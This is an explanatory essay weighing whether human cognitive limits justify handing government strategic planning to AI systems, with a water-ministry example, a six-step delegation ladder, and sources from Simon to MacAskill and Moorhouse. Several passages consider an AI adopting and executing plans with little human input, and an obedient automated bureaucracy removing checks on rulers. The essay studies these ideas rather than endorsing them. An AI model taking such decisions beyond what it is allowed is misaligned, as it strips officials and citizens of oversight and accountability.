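# Whether human cognitive limits justify delegating strategic government planning to AI systems

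## Strategic planning, human limits and degrees of delegation

Strategic planning in government means setting long-term goals and choosing the means, order and resources to reach them. Energy ministries, armies, health services and water authorities all do it. Some writers and governments now argue that officials face more data than they can read, effects they cannot trace and deadlines they cannot meet, and that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should therefore take over more of the planning, or all of it. Others disagree, for very different reasons. To follow the dispute, it helps to know what a plan consists of and how much of it a government might hand over.

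### What a strategic plan contains

In a complete plan, officials state goals, forecast the conditions they will face, compare and choose among options, set measures of progress and arrange a later review.

In an invented country, the water ministry has to write a ten-year national water plan. The country has one big river, a growing capital and a farming region that pumps its water from an aquifer, a layer of rock that holds groundwater. The plan's goals are to ration water in the capital in at most one of the ten summers and to halt the aquifer's decline by the final year. The forecasts cover rainfall, population and crops. The options include building a reservoir, building a desalination plant on the coast, repairing leaking mains and buying out some farmers' pumping rights. Somebody has to choose which options to combine and in what order to carry them out. The ministry might measure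 progress by the aquifer's level each spring and the share of water lost to leaks. Follow-up means checking, for example in year four, whether the repairs saved as much water as the engineers promised, and changing the plan if they did not.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies' budgets and performance, sets the format for agencies' strategic plans. Under OMB's *Agency Strategic Planning* (2025), each agency publishes a new plan about a year into a presidential term, looking at least four years ahead. OMB recommends two to five broad goals, with two to five objectives under each. For every objective, the agency describes the problem, the methods and resources it will use, the outside factors that could disrupt the work, and the evaluations it relied on. Agencies set yearly targets in a separate document. Under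 OMB's *Annual Agency Performance Planning and Reporting* (2025), they turn the long-term goals into performance goals and indicators for the current year and the next.

The outline for the strategic plan has no heading for options the agency considered and rejected. The public therefore sees the choice without the alternatives and cannot easily tell whether the drafter, human or machine, overlooked a better one.

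Agencies' follow-up on their plans is also weak. A 2024 law requires them to hold strategic reviews to assess whether their programmes contribute to their goals as planned. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined four of them and found that none had fully implemented the new requirements (*Government Performance Management*, 2026). The State Department would not confirm to GAO that it planned to hold a review in 2026.

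### Plans and cases

A planner in the water ministry works out how much water farming should get in ten years' time, while a permit officer there checks whether one farmer's application to drill a well meets the rules. The permit officer decides cases, as do the officials who rule on benefit claims and tax returns. Each case has a rule, facts about one person and, usually, an answer that a reviewer can check within months. There are also thousands of cases, so anyone with access to the files can count how often a system errs.

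The government makes the water plan once a decade, and no rule yields the right answer. The results appear years later and are hard to separate from luck, since a run of wet winters would make almost any plan look good. The choice between farm incomes and a safe water supply for the capital is also partly a choice of values.

Much of the research on AI in government concerns the handling of individual cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which examines why people feel they lose control, uses an imaginary tax office where an AI system checks every return first. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* covers chatbots and several automated tools, including some that determine eligibility for benefits. Some work does address policymaking, such as the short book *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, which deals with how AI changes the way governments formulate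 policy and take advice. But *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) distinguishes automating officials' routine tasks from optimising the policy itself, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to the tensions that optimising policy creates.

Current practice is consistent with this. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey of mostly rich countries, found that 31 of 36 members used AI for internal processes in 2025, but only 13 used it to support policymaking. The OECD attributes this gap partly to the higher stakes and more contestable judgements in policy work.

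A finding about individual cases may or may not carry over to planning, so each finding has to be considered separately. If busy officials approve whatever a computer suggests about a benefit claim, they may well do the same with a draft plan, since the habit has more to do with attention than with benefits. But an error rate on tax returns is poor evidence about the accuracy of a ten-year forecast of rainfall and crops.

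### Bounded rationality

Cognitive limits are bounds on how much people can attend to, remember, calculate and foresee in the time they have. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the standard account of how people decide within these limits, which he called bounded rationality. He was arguing against economists' model of a perfectly rational chooser. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) lists what that model requires: knowledge of every alternative, the ability to work out the consequences of each, certainty about how one will value those consequences now and later, and a single scale on which to compare them, however different they are.

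Nobody in a water ministry can compare every possible ten-year plan. If engineers list twenty possible projects, and the ministry can start each one in any of the ten years or never, there are 11 to the power of 20 possible plans, or about 670 billion billion. An optimiser would compare them all and choose the best. Real people look at a few options and take the first that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. He called the standard an option must meet the aspiration level. This level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a ministry that has rejected five unaffordable plans may be satisfied with a sixth that it would have rejected at the start.

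Satisficing is often sensible, because thinking takes time and effort. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, reasoning that looks deficient can turn out to have merit once that time and effort are counted. Computers have limits as well. Simon's example was chess, where an exact solution would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. A machine that checked a billion water plans a second would need about 21,000 years to check them all. Software can do far better than checking every plan, but Simon described a trade-off: a decision maker can find the best solution to a simplified world, or a good-enough solution to a more realistic one. Supporters of delegation therefore have to show that AI systems are less limited than officials in the respects that matter for planning, not just that officials have limits.

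AI systems should also be compared with whole organisations rather than with a single official. Simon thought that large organisations only make sense as a way of coping with human limits, because they split a decision among specialists and coordinate the results. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes the history of American administration in similar terms. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, a body of experts, because judges and legislators could not handle railway rates with enough speed or sophistication. Governments have therefore been delegating hard decisions on cognitive grounds for well over a century, though to other people rather than to AI systems.

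One of Simon's earliest observations suggests that more computing power would not settle some planning disputes. In the mid-1930s he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, yet they kept quarrelling over how to split the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. Neither could measure what an extra dollar would achieve on either side. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play with adult help. Faster calculation would not have ended the quarrel, because the two men had not agreed on what to calculate. An AI system dividing the money would also have had to start from someone's idea of what a playground was for.

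### Data, feedback and time

The argument for delegation bundles together three pressures on officials, and they do not always go together.

The most familiar limit is too much data, when people have all the information but no practical way to use it. In Caputo's example, American regulators took three years to change one number, the air-quality standard for fine particles, and had to process 700,000 public comments. That was a regulation, but a national strategic plan can draw a similar volume of comments. Caputo blames layers of legal procedure for part of the burden, so government creates some of the overload itself and could reduce it without AI.

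Nonlinear processes, whose effects are not proportional to their causes, pose a different problem. The disproportion often comes from feedback, delay or thresholds. Someone using an old shower turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and is scalded a few seconds later. The bather has mistaken a delay for the lack of an effect, a kind of mistake that psychologists have studied in experiments. People can make the same mistake with the aquifer over many years. Farmers pump slightly more each season and see little harm until the water drops below the reach of their wells and many wells fail at about the same time. More data may not help much, because the ministry could have a perfect reading from every well and still misjudge the danger if it lacked a good model of how pumping, rainfall and new drilling affect one another.

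Planners may also have all the information they need but too little time to read it. They usually have months, however. For the plans due in February 2026, OMB wanted the first draft components by 30 May 2025, a full draft in September and a final draft by 3 December. That schedule is tight for a large department, but a flood-control room may have only hours. Time pressure therefore looks like a fairly weak reason to delegate the writing of a plan. It is a better reason to want help revising one, for example when a severe drought arrives in year three. Even then, a faster computer would not shorten the part of the delay that comes from people having to consult one another. American agencies may change a plan between cycles, but significant changes go through OMB's review and the consultations with Congress that the law requires.

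### Six steps of delegation

Delegation here means giving an AI system a planning task, which can range from clerical work to exercising sovereign authority. Two people who both favour "delegating planning to AI" can therefore support very different arrangements. Six steps cover most of the range, and the water plan shows what the ministry would hand over at each.

1. Summarising evidence. The system reads the well records, the engineering studies and ten thousand letters from the public, and writes a digest. Officials do the rest, though they now work from whatever the digest includes.
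2. Forecasting. The system estimates rainfall, population and demand, and how far the aquifer will fall if nobody changes anything. Officials decide what to do about it.
3. Drafting options. The system puts together four packages, with costs: one built around the reservoir, one around desalination, one around mains repairs and one around the buy-out of pumping rights. The minister can pick any of them or none, but is unlikely to pick a fifth that nobody drew up.
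4. Recommending one. The system ranks the packages and puts the buy-out first. To rank them at all it needs a weight for farm incomes against the capital's supply, and that weight has to come from somewhere.
5. Deciding unless a person objects. The buy-out becomes national policy on 1 March unless the minister stops it.
6. Deciding and executing. The system adopts the plan, pays the farmers, signs the building contracts, sets each year's pumping limits and rewrites them when the rains fail. This takes agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input at each step.

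Up to step four, a person still makes the choice, which is usually called decision support. At step five, a plan goes ahead if the minister does nothing, whereas at step four no plan is adopted until the minister chooses one. The change looks small on paper, since the minister can say no in either case, but the minister who fails to respond may be the same overloaded official whose limits were the original argument for delegation.

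The lower steps also carry risks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which sets out five levels of autonomy that an organisation might allow an AI agent, notes that even a system that only advises can indirectly degrade human decisions. The steps also differ in difficulty. In *Generative AI for Strategic Plan Development*, Ponnock (2025) broke a government strategic plan into vision, goals, measurements, strategies and activities, and matched each part to a mental task. Ponnock rated summarising documents as low in complexity and recommending a course of action as far harder, because a recommendation often requires understanding the situation, weighing trade-offs and grasping a very large range of possible solutions. This initial assessment dates from August 2023, when AI systems were much weaker, so the order of difficulty is more useful than any conclusion about what AI cannot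 do.

Ladders of this kind predate modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) summarises the lowest level as one where the human makes and implements every decision. At the highest level, the computer acts alone and informs the human only if it decides to.

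A more recent scale defines levels of autonomy by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs everything, while the observer can only watch. The paper keeps the model, its tools and the user's request the same at every level to illustrate that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Likewise, the ministry can buy a stronger model without delegating more to it, and proof that a model forecasts rainfall well is not yet a reason to let it set pumping limits. The ministry can also use different levels for different tasks, letting software open and close sluice gates within fixed limits while people decide how much water the farms get.

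The user-based ladder leaves out everyone except the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever makes the initial request. For the water plan, that would be the ministry, but several million people who never use the system would live with the result.

There are four competing views on how far a government should delegate planning to AI. The first is that officials can no longer cope and that governments should adopt the higher degrees of delegation. People who hold the second view accept much of that diagnosis but would keep AI as an adviser. The third view, which draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that no planner, human or AI, can gather the knowledge a central plan needs. The fourth is that planning is a political responsibility, which a government may not pass to a machine however well the machine plans.

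## The case for handing planning to AI

To justify handing strategic planning to AI systems, a supporter has to establish five premises:

1. The analysis that planning now requires is more than officials can handle.
2. Government plans are worse as a result.
3. AI systems can handle the analysis and would plan better.
4. No smaller remedy, such as more staff, simpler rules or AI advisers, would close the gap.
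5. The costs of delegation do not outweigh the gain.

The case for delegation depends on all five premises. Officials in a water ministry could be months behind on their reading and still write a sound plan if nothing in the unread pages would change it. The plan could also be poor for a reason unrelated to analysis, such as a minister's promise to farmers. If an AI system would plan just as badly, the ministry has little reason to switch. If thirty more hydrologists would fix the plan, the ministry should hire them instead. Even a better plan may not justify delegation if the ministry can no longer explain it or change course.

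The premises get harder to defend as the system takes on more responsibility. A ministry that wants software to summarise ten thousand letters needs only modest versions of them. To justify letting a system adopt the plan and sign the contracts, the ministry has to show, among other things, that advice from the same system would not have been enough. Few writers argue for that much delegation. The strongest case combines arguments from different people, some of whom would not accept the conclusion.

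### Overload and bad plans

*The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) gives the most sweeping account of the overload. Atreides, chief operating officer of the Seattle company AGI Laboratory, argues that government has outgrown human "cognitive bandwidth", roughly the amount of information a mind can work through. As knowledge grows, specialists take on narrower and deeper subjects, and much gets lost when they try to talk across the gaps between them. Many people start to simplify what they read at about ten pages, yet the United States tariff schedule, the list of duties on imports, ran to 4,334 pages in one 2022 revision. Bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages.

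When people have more information than they can process, they fall back on cognitive biases, mental shortcuts that save time but produce systematic errors. Atreides thinks the problem reinforces itself because legislators add new laws on top of old ones, each layer creates new loopholes, and corrupt people exploit them, making the system even less efficient.

The length of the tariff schedule, 4,334 pages, is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can use the schedule without holding all of it in mind. A customs officer checking a crate of bicycles needs only the pages on bicycles. Long documents overwhelm an organisation when their parts affect one another, as when a higher duty on steel raises the cost of making bicycles domestically. A page count does not measure how much the parts affect one another.

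The Colorado River is a better example because it involves a real long-term plan. Beginning with a compact in 1922, the south-western states allocated 15 million acre-feet of its water a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). The river's average flow was significantly lower, and the flow varied a good deal from year to year. Atreides blames the over-allocation for depleted groundwater, sinking land and crumbling infrastructure, and even for a drought of more than twenty years, although over-allocating water does not reduce rainfall.

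The plan was certainly bad, but it is less clear that human cognitive limits made it bad or kept it in force. Comparing the allocation with the flow requires only simple subtraction, and the federal Bureau of Reclamation publishes the flow records. Better forecasting might have helped the negotiators in 1922, but it would help their successors less, because they can look up the figures and still have to decide which state gives up water.

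In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), the American legal scholars Coglianese and Lai sort individual failings in decision-making into six groups: limits of memory and alertness, neglect of the system that produces a signal, loss aversion, hindsight and availability bias, confirmation bias, and racial and gender bias. Neglect of the system matters a great deal for planning. For example, a ministry that cancels its desalination plant after two wet winters is reacting to recent weather and ignoring the region's long-term climate.

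Working in groups does not reliably help. Research that Coglianese and Lai cite suggests that when individuals share a bias, groups tend to exaggerate it. Members also suppress doubts to keep the peace (groupthink) or leave the work to others (social loafing). A committee can even fail when every member is diligent and consistent. Suppose three ministers rank the water projects like this:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
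|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Reservoir | Repairs | Desalination |
| Finance | Repairs | Desalination | Reservoir |
| Cities | Desalination | Reservoir | Repairs |

A three-member committee can prefer a reservoir to repairs, repairs to desalination, and desalination to the reservoir, each by two votes to one. It could then keep changing its choice indefinitely. An AI system could identify this cycle at once, but it could not find the majority's favourite, because no option beats both of the others.

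Coglianese and Lai's larger examples are the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the American response to COVID-19. In the Cuban case, President Kennedy and his advisers asked few questions about risks and fallback options. Before the Challenger launch, the key people were tired and under group pressure. Coglianese and Lai do not claim that AI would have prevented any of these disasters. The cases are good evidence that officials make terrible decisions, but not that they do so because the decisions require too much analysis, since Kennedy's advisers could have asked about a fallback in an afternoon.

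*Modeling Through* (Calo, 2022) links human limits to bad plans more directly. Calo, a law professor, starts from a 1959 essay in which the political economist Charles Lindblom contrasted two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, officials weigh every relevant value and consequence and design the best policy from the ground up. Lindblom thought people could do this only for fairly simple problems. Officials therefore use the "branch" method, which he called muddling through. They pursue a specific goal, watch for side effects and fix them one at a time.

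Muddling can harm people before the government corrects its mistakes. As Calo points out, a government that waits for unintended consequences to appear is using its citizens as guinea pigs. The water ministry might buy out the farmers' pumping rights and find in year four that the farm towns are emptying. It can then change the policy, but the school has already closed and the families have left. If a computer model could have predicted this, the ministry's limited foresight made the plan worse.

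### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Supporters can also put the overload claim in mathematical form using the law of requisite variety, which says that the number of different responses available to a controller limits how well it can control anything. The law comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations.

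Suppose the water ministry faces 1,024 possible disturbances, each a different combination of drought, flood, population growth and crop prices, and has 16 possible responses. Suppose also that under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Any given outcome can then arise from at most 16 disturbances, one for each response. Across all 1,024 disturbances, there will therefore be at least 1,024 ÷ 16 = 64 different outcomes, however well the ministry chooses its responses.

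Variety is easier to handle in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. The disturbances come to 10 bits (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024), the responses to 4 bits and the outcomes to at least 6 bits, so the division turns into a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of responses, all in bits. K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances before anyone acts. If a large reservoir provides 2 bits of buffering, the minimum number of outcomes falls from 64 to 16.

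Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected the law with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove. The ministry is a kind of correction channel that receives reports of problems and sends out remedies, and its capacity limits how much it can correct.

The law supports the case for AI up to a point. If officials can distinguish only four kinds of disturbance, they will use at most four of their 16 responses, and the minimum number of outcomes rises to 256. An AI system that distinguished the disturbances more finely could lower the minimum to 64. More analysis could not reduce it further. For that, the ministry would need more buffering or new responses, such as the legal power to set pumping limits district by district.

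The law also doesn't specify who must supply the variety. An AI planner could do it, but so could a larger staff, or thousands of farmers who each adjust their own pumps. Hayek argued against central planners that the knowledge they need is scattered among people like these farmers. Control also doesn't always require as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this common version of the law because it ignores buffering, and gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment by moving at random either more or less often. The number of possible outcomes also doesn't show how harmful they are. If all 64 leave the aquifer within a metre of its target, the ministry has little to worry about.

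### Human planners and machine planners

*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that officials should ask whether people or AI systems would do a given task better, and should not demand perfection from AI alone. It treats human decision-making as an algorithm too, a series of steps that leads to a result, whether in the brain or in the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. These human processes are also opaque, biased and unaccountable, which are common objections to AI. The comparison is a fair standard for planning, so anyone who rejects an AI-made water plan because nobody can fully trace its reasoning should also ask how well anybody can trace the reasoning of a cabinet committee.

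*Assessing Automated Administration*, by Coglianese and Lai, cites research estimating that using algorithms in bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42 per cent with no rise in crime. Another study suggested that regulators who used machine learning to choose which factories to inspect could find up to 600 per cent more violators of water pollution rules. Coglianese and Lai add that repairing one faulty system may be easier than retraining many officials. However, a mistake in a single national system affects every district at once, whereas separate officials make different mistakes.

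Bail and inspections are individual cases, however, and by Coglianese and Lai's own standard, the case for AI is much weaker for a national plan than for inspections. In their short essay *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), they say officials should check that they can specify the goal precisely, that they have relevant and current data, and that the system improves on existing practice. An inspection algorithm can meet all three conditions within a year or so. For the water plan, ministers disagree about the goal, the country has made only a few earlier plans, and nobody will know for a decade whether the new one was an improvement.

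The machine-learning systems of 2022 usually needed a precise objective and a large set of past examples, while a language model can now draft a water plan from a page of instructions. This makes the conditions easy to skip, but they still matter because someone has to be able to tell whether the plan is any good.

Calo's examples of chess and weather forecasting help show which parts of planning suit machines. Computers play chess far better than people, and chess has fixed rules and an agreed way to win. Weather forecasters feed billions of readings from satellites, balloons and aircraft into their models, and can check each forecast against the next day's weather. Estimating rainfall and river flow is similar to forecasting the weather. Predicting how farm towns will respond to a buy-out is much less similar, and deciding how much the towns' survival is worth is not a forecasting problem.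 Calo found that federal agencies mostly used AI to speed up existing tasks, and that even their cost-benefit analyses seemed to rely on nothing more advanced than spreadsheets. Better modelling may therefore improve planning a great deal, but only measuring its performance can show how much.

Atreides dismisses the AI systems of 2022 as narrow tools that work by probability and do not understand what they produce. Atreides looks forward instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as a system that performs a wide variety of tasks at least as well as an average person and has consciousness, emotions and free will. An AGI could enlarge its own mind to fit the problem, study a whole system of government in detail and check its data for bias. Developers would give each country's AGI a fondness for the local culture. Atreides chose four writers, four comedians, four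 poets and four philosophers for a first demonstration system to favour.

Atreides offers no test of such a planner against human ones, and the paper mentions that AGI Laboratory was preparing systems of this kind, so the author had a stake in the idea. The dismissal of narrow AI is also dated, because language models have improved greatly since 2022. But the argument still works without its oddest requirement, since reading 4,334 pages or modelling a river doesn't obviously require free will or emotions. A supporter today could drop that requirement and claim that ordinary AI systems already have the bandwidth Atreides was looking for.

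### Cybersyn and OGAS

The Soviet Union considered computer-aided planning on a national scale long before modern AI. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov made an early version of the overload argument, estimating in 1962 that if planners kept using paper, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980. He proposed OGAS, a national network with a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local terminals, to collect economic data and help direct the economy in real time. Glushkov wanted at least 100 billion roubles. The leadership refused the money in 1970, largely because of infighting among ministries. The finance minister saw the network as a threat to his own department. A year later the Communist Party congress backed only an expansion of local information systems.

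Chile got further with fewer resources. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government brought in the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help it run newly nationalised industries. Beer's Project Cybersyn used telex machines to send figures on output, raw materials and absenteeism from factories to a mainframe computer in Santiago, where software looked for abnormal readings. If a factory did not solve its problem within a set time, the alert went up a level. Officials would discuss the alerts that reached the top in an operations room. Beer wanted to leave as many decisions as possible to the factories, which would let them supply much of the variety that Ashby's law requires.

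Cybersyn's best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and the government used the telex network to keep supplies moving with about 200 trucks. This success depended more on communication than on computing. Engineers had modelled only about twenty factories by the military coup in September 1973, after which the army destroyed the operations room. Neither project ran long enough, or fully enough, to show whether computers would have planned better than officials. They suggest that a planning system needs powerful supporters, because the army ended Cybersyn and rival ministries ended the other project.

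### Why a smaller remedy might not be enough

Atreides considers several alternatives to AGI and rejects them all. Consultants have the same cognitive limits as officials, and may care more about their fees than about the result. Procedures meant to reduce bias add complexity, which pushes people back towards bias. Atreides argues that simplifying government works only while somebody still understands the whole system.

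The last objection is the most interesting because someone who removes a rule without understanding it may learn its purpose too late. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Atreides draws. An official can merge two overlapping forms without understanding the entire government, and a legislature could trim the procedures that slowed Caputo's air-quality regulators without needing a new kind of mind.

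The AGI in Atreides's paper also gives only advice and analysis, "without directly making any governing decisions". That puts it no higher than step four on the ladder of delegation, where people still choose. This limit is slightly less clear where Atreides calls it "absolutely critical" that governments seek and adopt such advice. If ministers must always follow the AGI's recommendations, it is in effect making the decisions.

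In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a much stronger reason to doubt that advice will be enough. They argue that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. By their estimate, the computing power needed for the same AI work falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would expand AI research effort about 25-fold a year. If they continue until AI systems do as much research as people do, total research effort will then grow far faster than it ever has.

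To show what that would mean for governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a single decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days, would be over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led them to take a very different and much riskier course. The faster pace would be a problem only because people's thinking, their conversations and their institutions' timetables would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the same century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

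If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, the water ministry would see a decade's worth of change in the year it spent writing its ten-year plan, and the plan's technical assumptions might be out of date by the time it was finished. An AI adviser could cut the drafting, but not the consultation, to an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human brains and the pace of institutional schedules to hold back good decisions even with superintelligent advisers. A supporter of full delegation can go further and argue that if people are the bottleneck, a faster adviser only gives them more advice to work through.

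MacAskill and Moorhouse do not conclude that governments should hand planning to AI. They argue that governments cannot leave every challenge to future AI systems, because some challenges will arrive before the systems are good enough to help, and some opportunities will close early. For example, the United States and China might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will build it first. Once one of them has built it, that country would have little reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that governments prepare early, train civil servants to use AI and perhaps slow the fastest period of change. They also suggest postponing some decisions until governments have better advice, for example through a temporary international ban on sending probes to settle other star systems.

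Their argument is still the best available reason to think that AI advice alone might fail, but it depends on their forecast about timing. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at more than half, and think one could quite plausibly start in the next ten years. An explosion would not affect all planning equally. Faster research would not make an aquifer refill faster, so the ministry would have to rethink its desalination cost estimates long before its groundwater targets.

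### Whether the gain is worth the cost

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggests that responsible use of machine learning might serve expertise and accountability better than current practice does, despite the usual objection that delegation weakens democratic control. Under American constitutional law, Congress may delegate lawmaking power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, but courts have accepted phrases as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A machine-learning system needs a goal stated with mathematical precision, so Coglianese and Lai think that delegating to one could make government more accountable.

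A precise goal makes it easier to see what a system is optimizing for, but someone still has to choose that goal and may choose the wrong one. Language models have weakened the argument further because they do not need a precise goal. A minister can ask one for a water plan "in the public interest" and receive a polished document in which the choice between supplying farms and supplying households is hard to find.

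Caputo's answer is better because it starts from the accountability that governments have already lost. Governments need expert agencies to manage complicated technology, but the more expert the agencies become, the less anyone else can follow them. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. Justice John Paul Stevens acknowledged the difficulty while the Supreme Court was considering a technical dispute over emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." AI might ease this problem if courts, legislators and the public could use it to question huge official records easily. Delegation could then come with better oversight than people have now. But this depends on the overseers having good AI tools too, and a government that bought an AI planner for the ministry but no AI tools for parliament would make the trap worse. Caputo would also require agencies to document and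 audit their systems.

One of the most serious costs would be the loss of a check on rulers, which could happen even if the plans were good. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now depend on supporters to run the state, and that those supporters can abandon them. A ruler with a fully obedient automated bureaucracy would no longer need them. A water ministry staffed by people may be slow and forgetful, but its engineers can refuse to cut off water to a rebellious province.

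## The case for AI as adviser only, and what governments do now

People who want AI only as an adviser mostly accept that planners are overloaded, but they conclude that planners need better tools and should keep making the decisions. If a water ministry only takes advice from an AI system, its engineers can still refuse an order and its minister can still reject a plan. Supporters of this approach think both checks are worth keeping. In 2025, most governments in the OECD's survey had not yet tried using AI to advise planners.

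### An exoskeleton for planners

Pérez-Ortiz (2024), a computer scientist at University College London, begins *From Prediction to Foresight* with work that people already cannot do unaided. Climate scientists rely on simulations that involve far more calculation than a human mind can manage, and during the COVID-19 pandemic governments needed models to understand how fast the virus would spread. These models informed policy but did not set it. Pérez-Ortiz wants AI to play the same part, as a "cognitive exoskeleton" that strengthens people's thinking but leaves the decisions to them.

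Much of the argument depends on the difference between prediction and foresight. A prediction is an estimate of what will probably happen, while foresight means exploring several possible futures, including unlikely ones, and discussing which people would prefer. The water ministry might predict that the aquifer will fall by nine metres in ten years. In a foresight exercise, it would also ask what happens if a neighbouring country dams the river, or if farmers switch from cotton to olives, and whether people in the farm towns would welcome that switch. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it describes. If the ministry announces that the farm towns will empty, banks may stop lending there and young people may leave sooner.

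Pérez-Ortiz would give AI most of the first three steps on the ladder of delegation, up to drafting options. An AI system could find overlooked research, write scenarios and run a "digital twin" of the river basin, a computer replica on which officials can test policies. It could also use the replica to search for the policy that works best, which comes close to step four, recommending one option. People would still choose the policy, because policymaking involves questioning assumptions, building consensus and making ethical judgements, which are hard to turn into a formula that software can maximise.

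Pérez-Ortiz also wrote that AI lacked common sense and reasoning. That objection is weaker now, because language models have become much better at both. The point about consensus is still valid. Farmers who spent months negotiating a limit on pumping have some reason to respect it, which they would not have if an AI system had produced the same limit overnight.

The form of the advice matters too. *Will AI replace policymakers?*, an essay by Pérez-Ortiz for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, compares two tools for detecting skin cancer. One only labels a lesion as cancerous or not. The other gives probabilities, marks the parts of the image that most affected its result and shows similar cases, so the dermatologist has grounds to disagree with it. A water adviser of the second kind would show the minister how its ranking changes if rainfall drops by a tenth, or if farm jobs count for more.

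The essay concludes that AI should never replace policymakers, but in a 2020 survey that Pérez-Ortiz cites, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm.

### Rules for using language models

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) sets out working rules for officials. It treats policymaking as information processing by people with scarce attention, and divides it into four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting policies. A language model may help with all four, under five conditions: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

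Control would mean that the water ministry chooses the model and its tasks, and keeps enough skilled staff to write a plan without it. For rigour, officials would check the model's output against the original sources. Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness means asking whose views are missing from the output, perhaps those of herders who appear in few written records, and looking for them elsewhere. Transparency would require the ministry to disclose how it used the model, in more detail if the model supplied ideas than if it corrected the grammar.

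These rules cover step one and the writing in step three. The four functions include comparing large amounts of information, but not forecasting or ranking options. Fourie and colleagues limit AI to these functions because only a person can answer for a policy. They compare a language model to a calculator that returns plausible text instead of exact numbers and does not understand what it is doing.

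Even if a model understood hydrology better than anyone alive, farmers who lost their pumping rights would still want to question a minister about the decision. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to keep AI as an adviser than any current weakness of AI, because better models won't remove the need for it.

The rules use up some of the time the model saves. The ministry wants a digest of ten thousand letters because nobody has time to read them all, so officials can't check the digest against every letter. They could read 500 chosen at random, and would probably notice if the digest misrepresented the general mood. But if only one letter reports a poisoned well, the sample has a one-in-twenty chance of including it.

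Fourie and colleagues themselves used a language model to help collect and synthesise sources, to criticise parts of the text, to produce the first draft of the summary table and to help with the final edit. They checked the facts and took responsibility for the argument. Three people can do that for a short document much more easily than a ministry can for a national plan.

### How foresight specialists use AI

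Foresight specialists, who explore possible futures, already use AI mainly as an assistant. The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a survey of 167 specialists from 55 countries in government, business, universities and civil society. Two-thirds were using AI by mid-2025. Of those, 69 per cent used it to analyse trends, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent to scan for early signs of change.

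Most were using AI to gather and organise material, which sped up their work by about 10 to 15 per cent. On a plan that takes a year, that would save five to eight weeks. More advanced users had AI suggest scenarios and look for weak points in human ideas. A very small number had built AI tools or agents into the whole process, from detecting signals to stress-testing scenarios. Even then, the result was a set of possible futures for someone else to act on, so all of these uses belong to the first three steps.

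The specialists had practical reasons for stopping there. The most common worry, which 30 per cent raised, was that AI's output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12 per cent complained that its sources and logic were hidden, so they had to spend time auditing it. Many thought AI draws too heavily on existing knowledge to spot unlikely disruptions. Only 53 per cent of government specialists felt they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93 per cent in the private sector.

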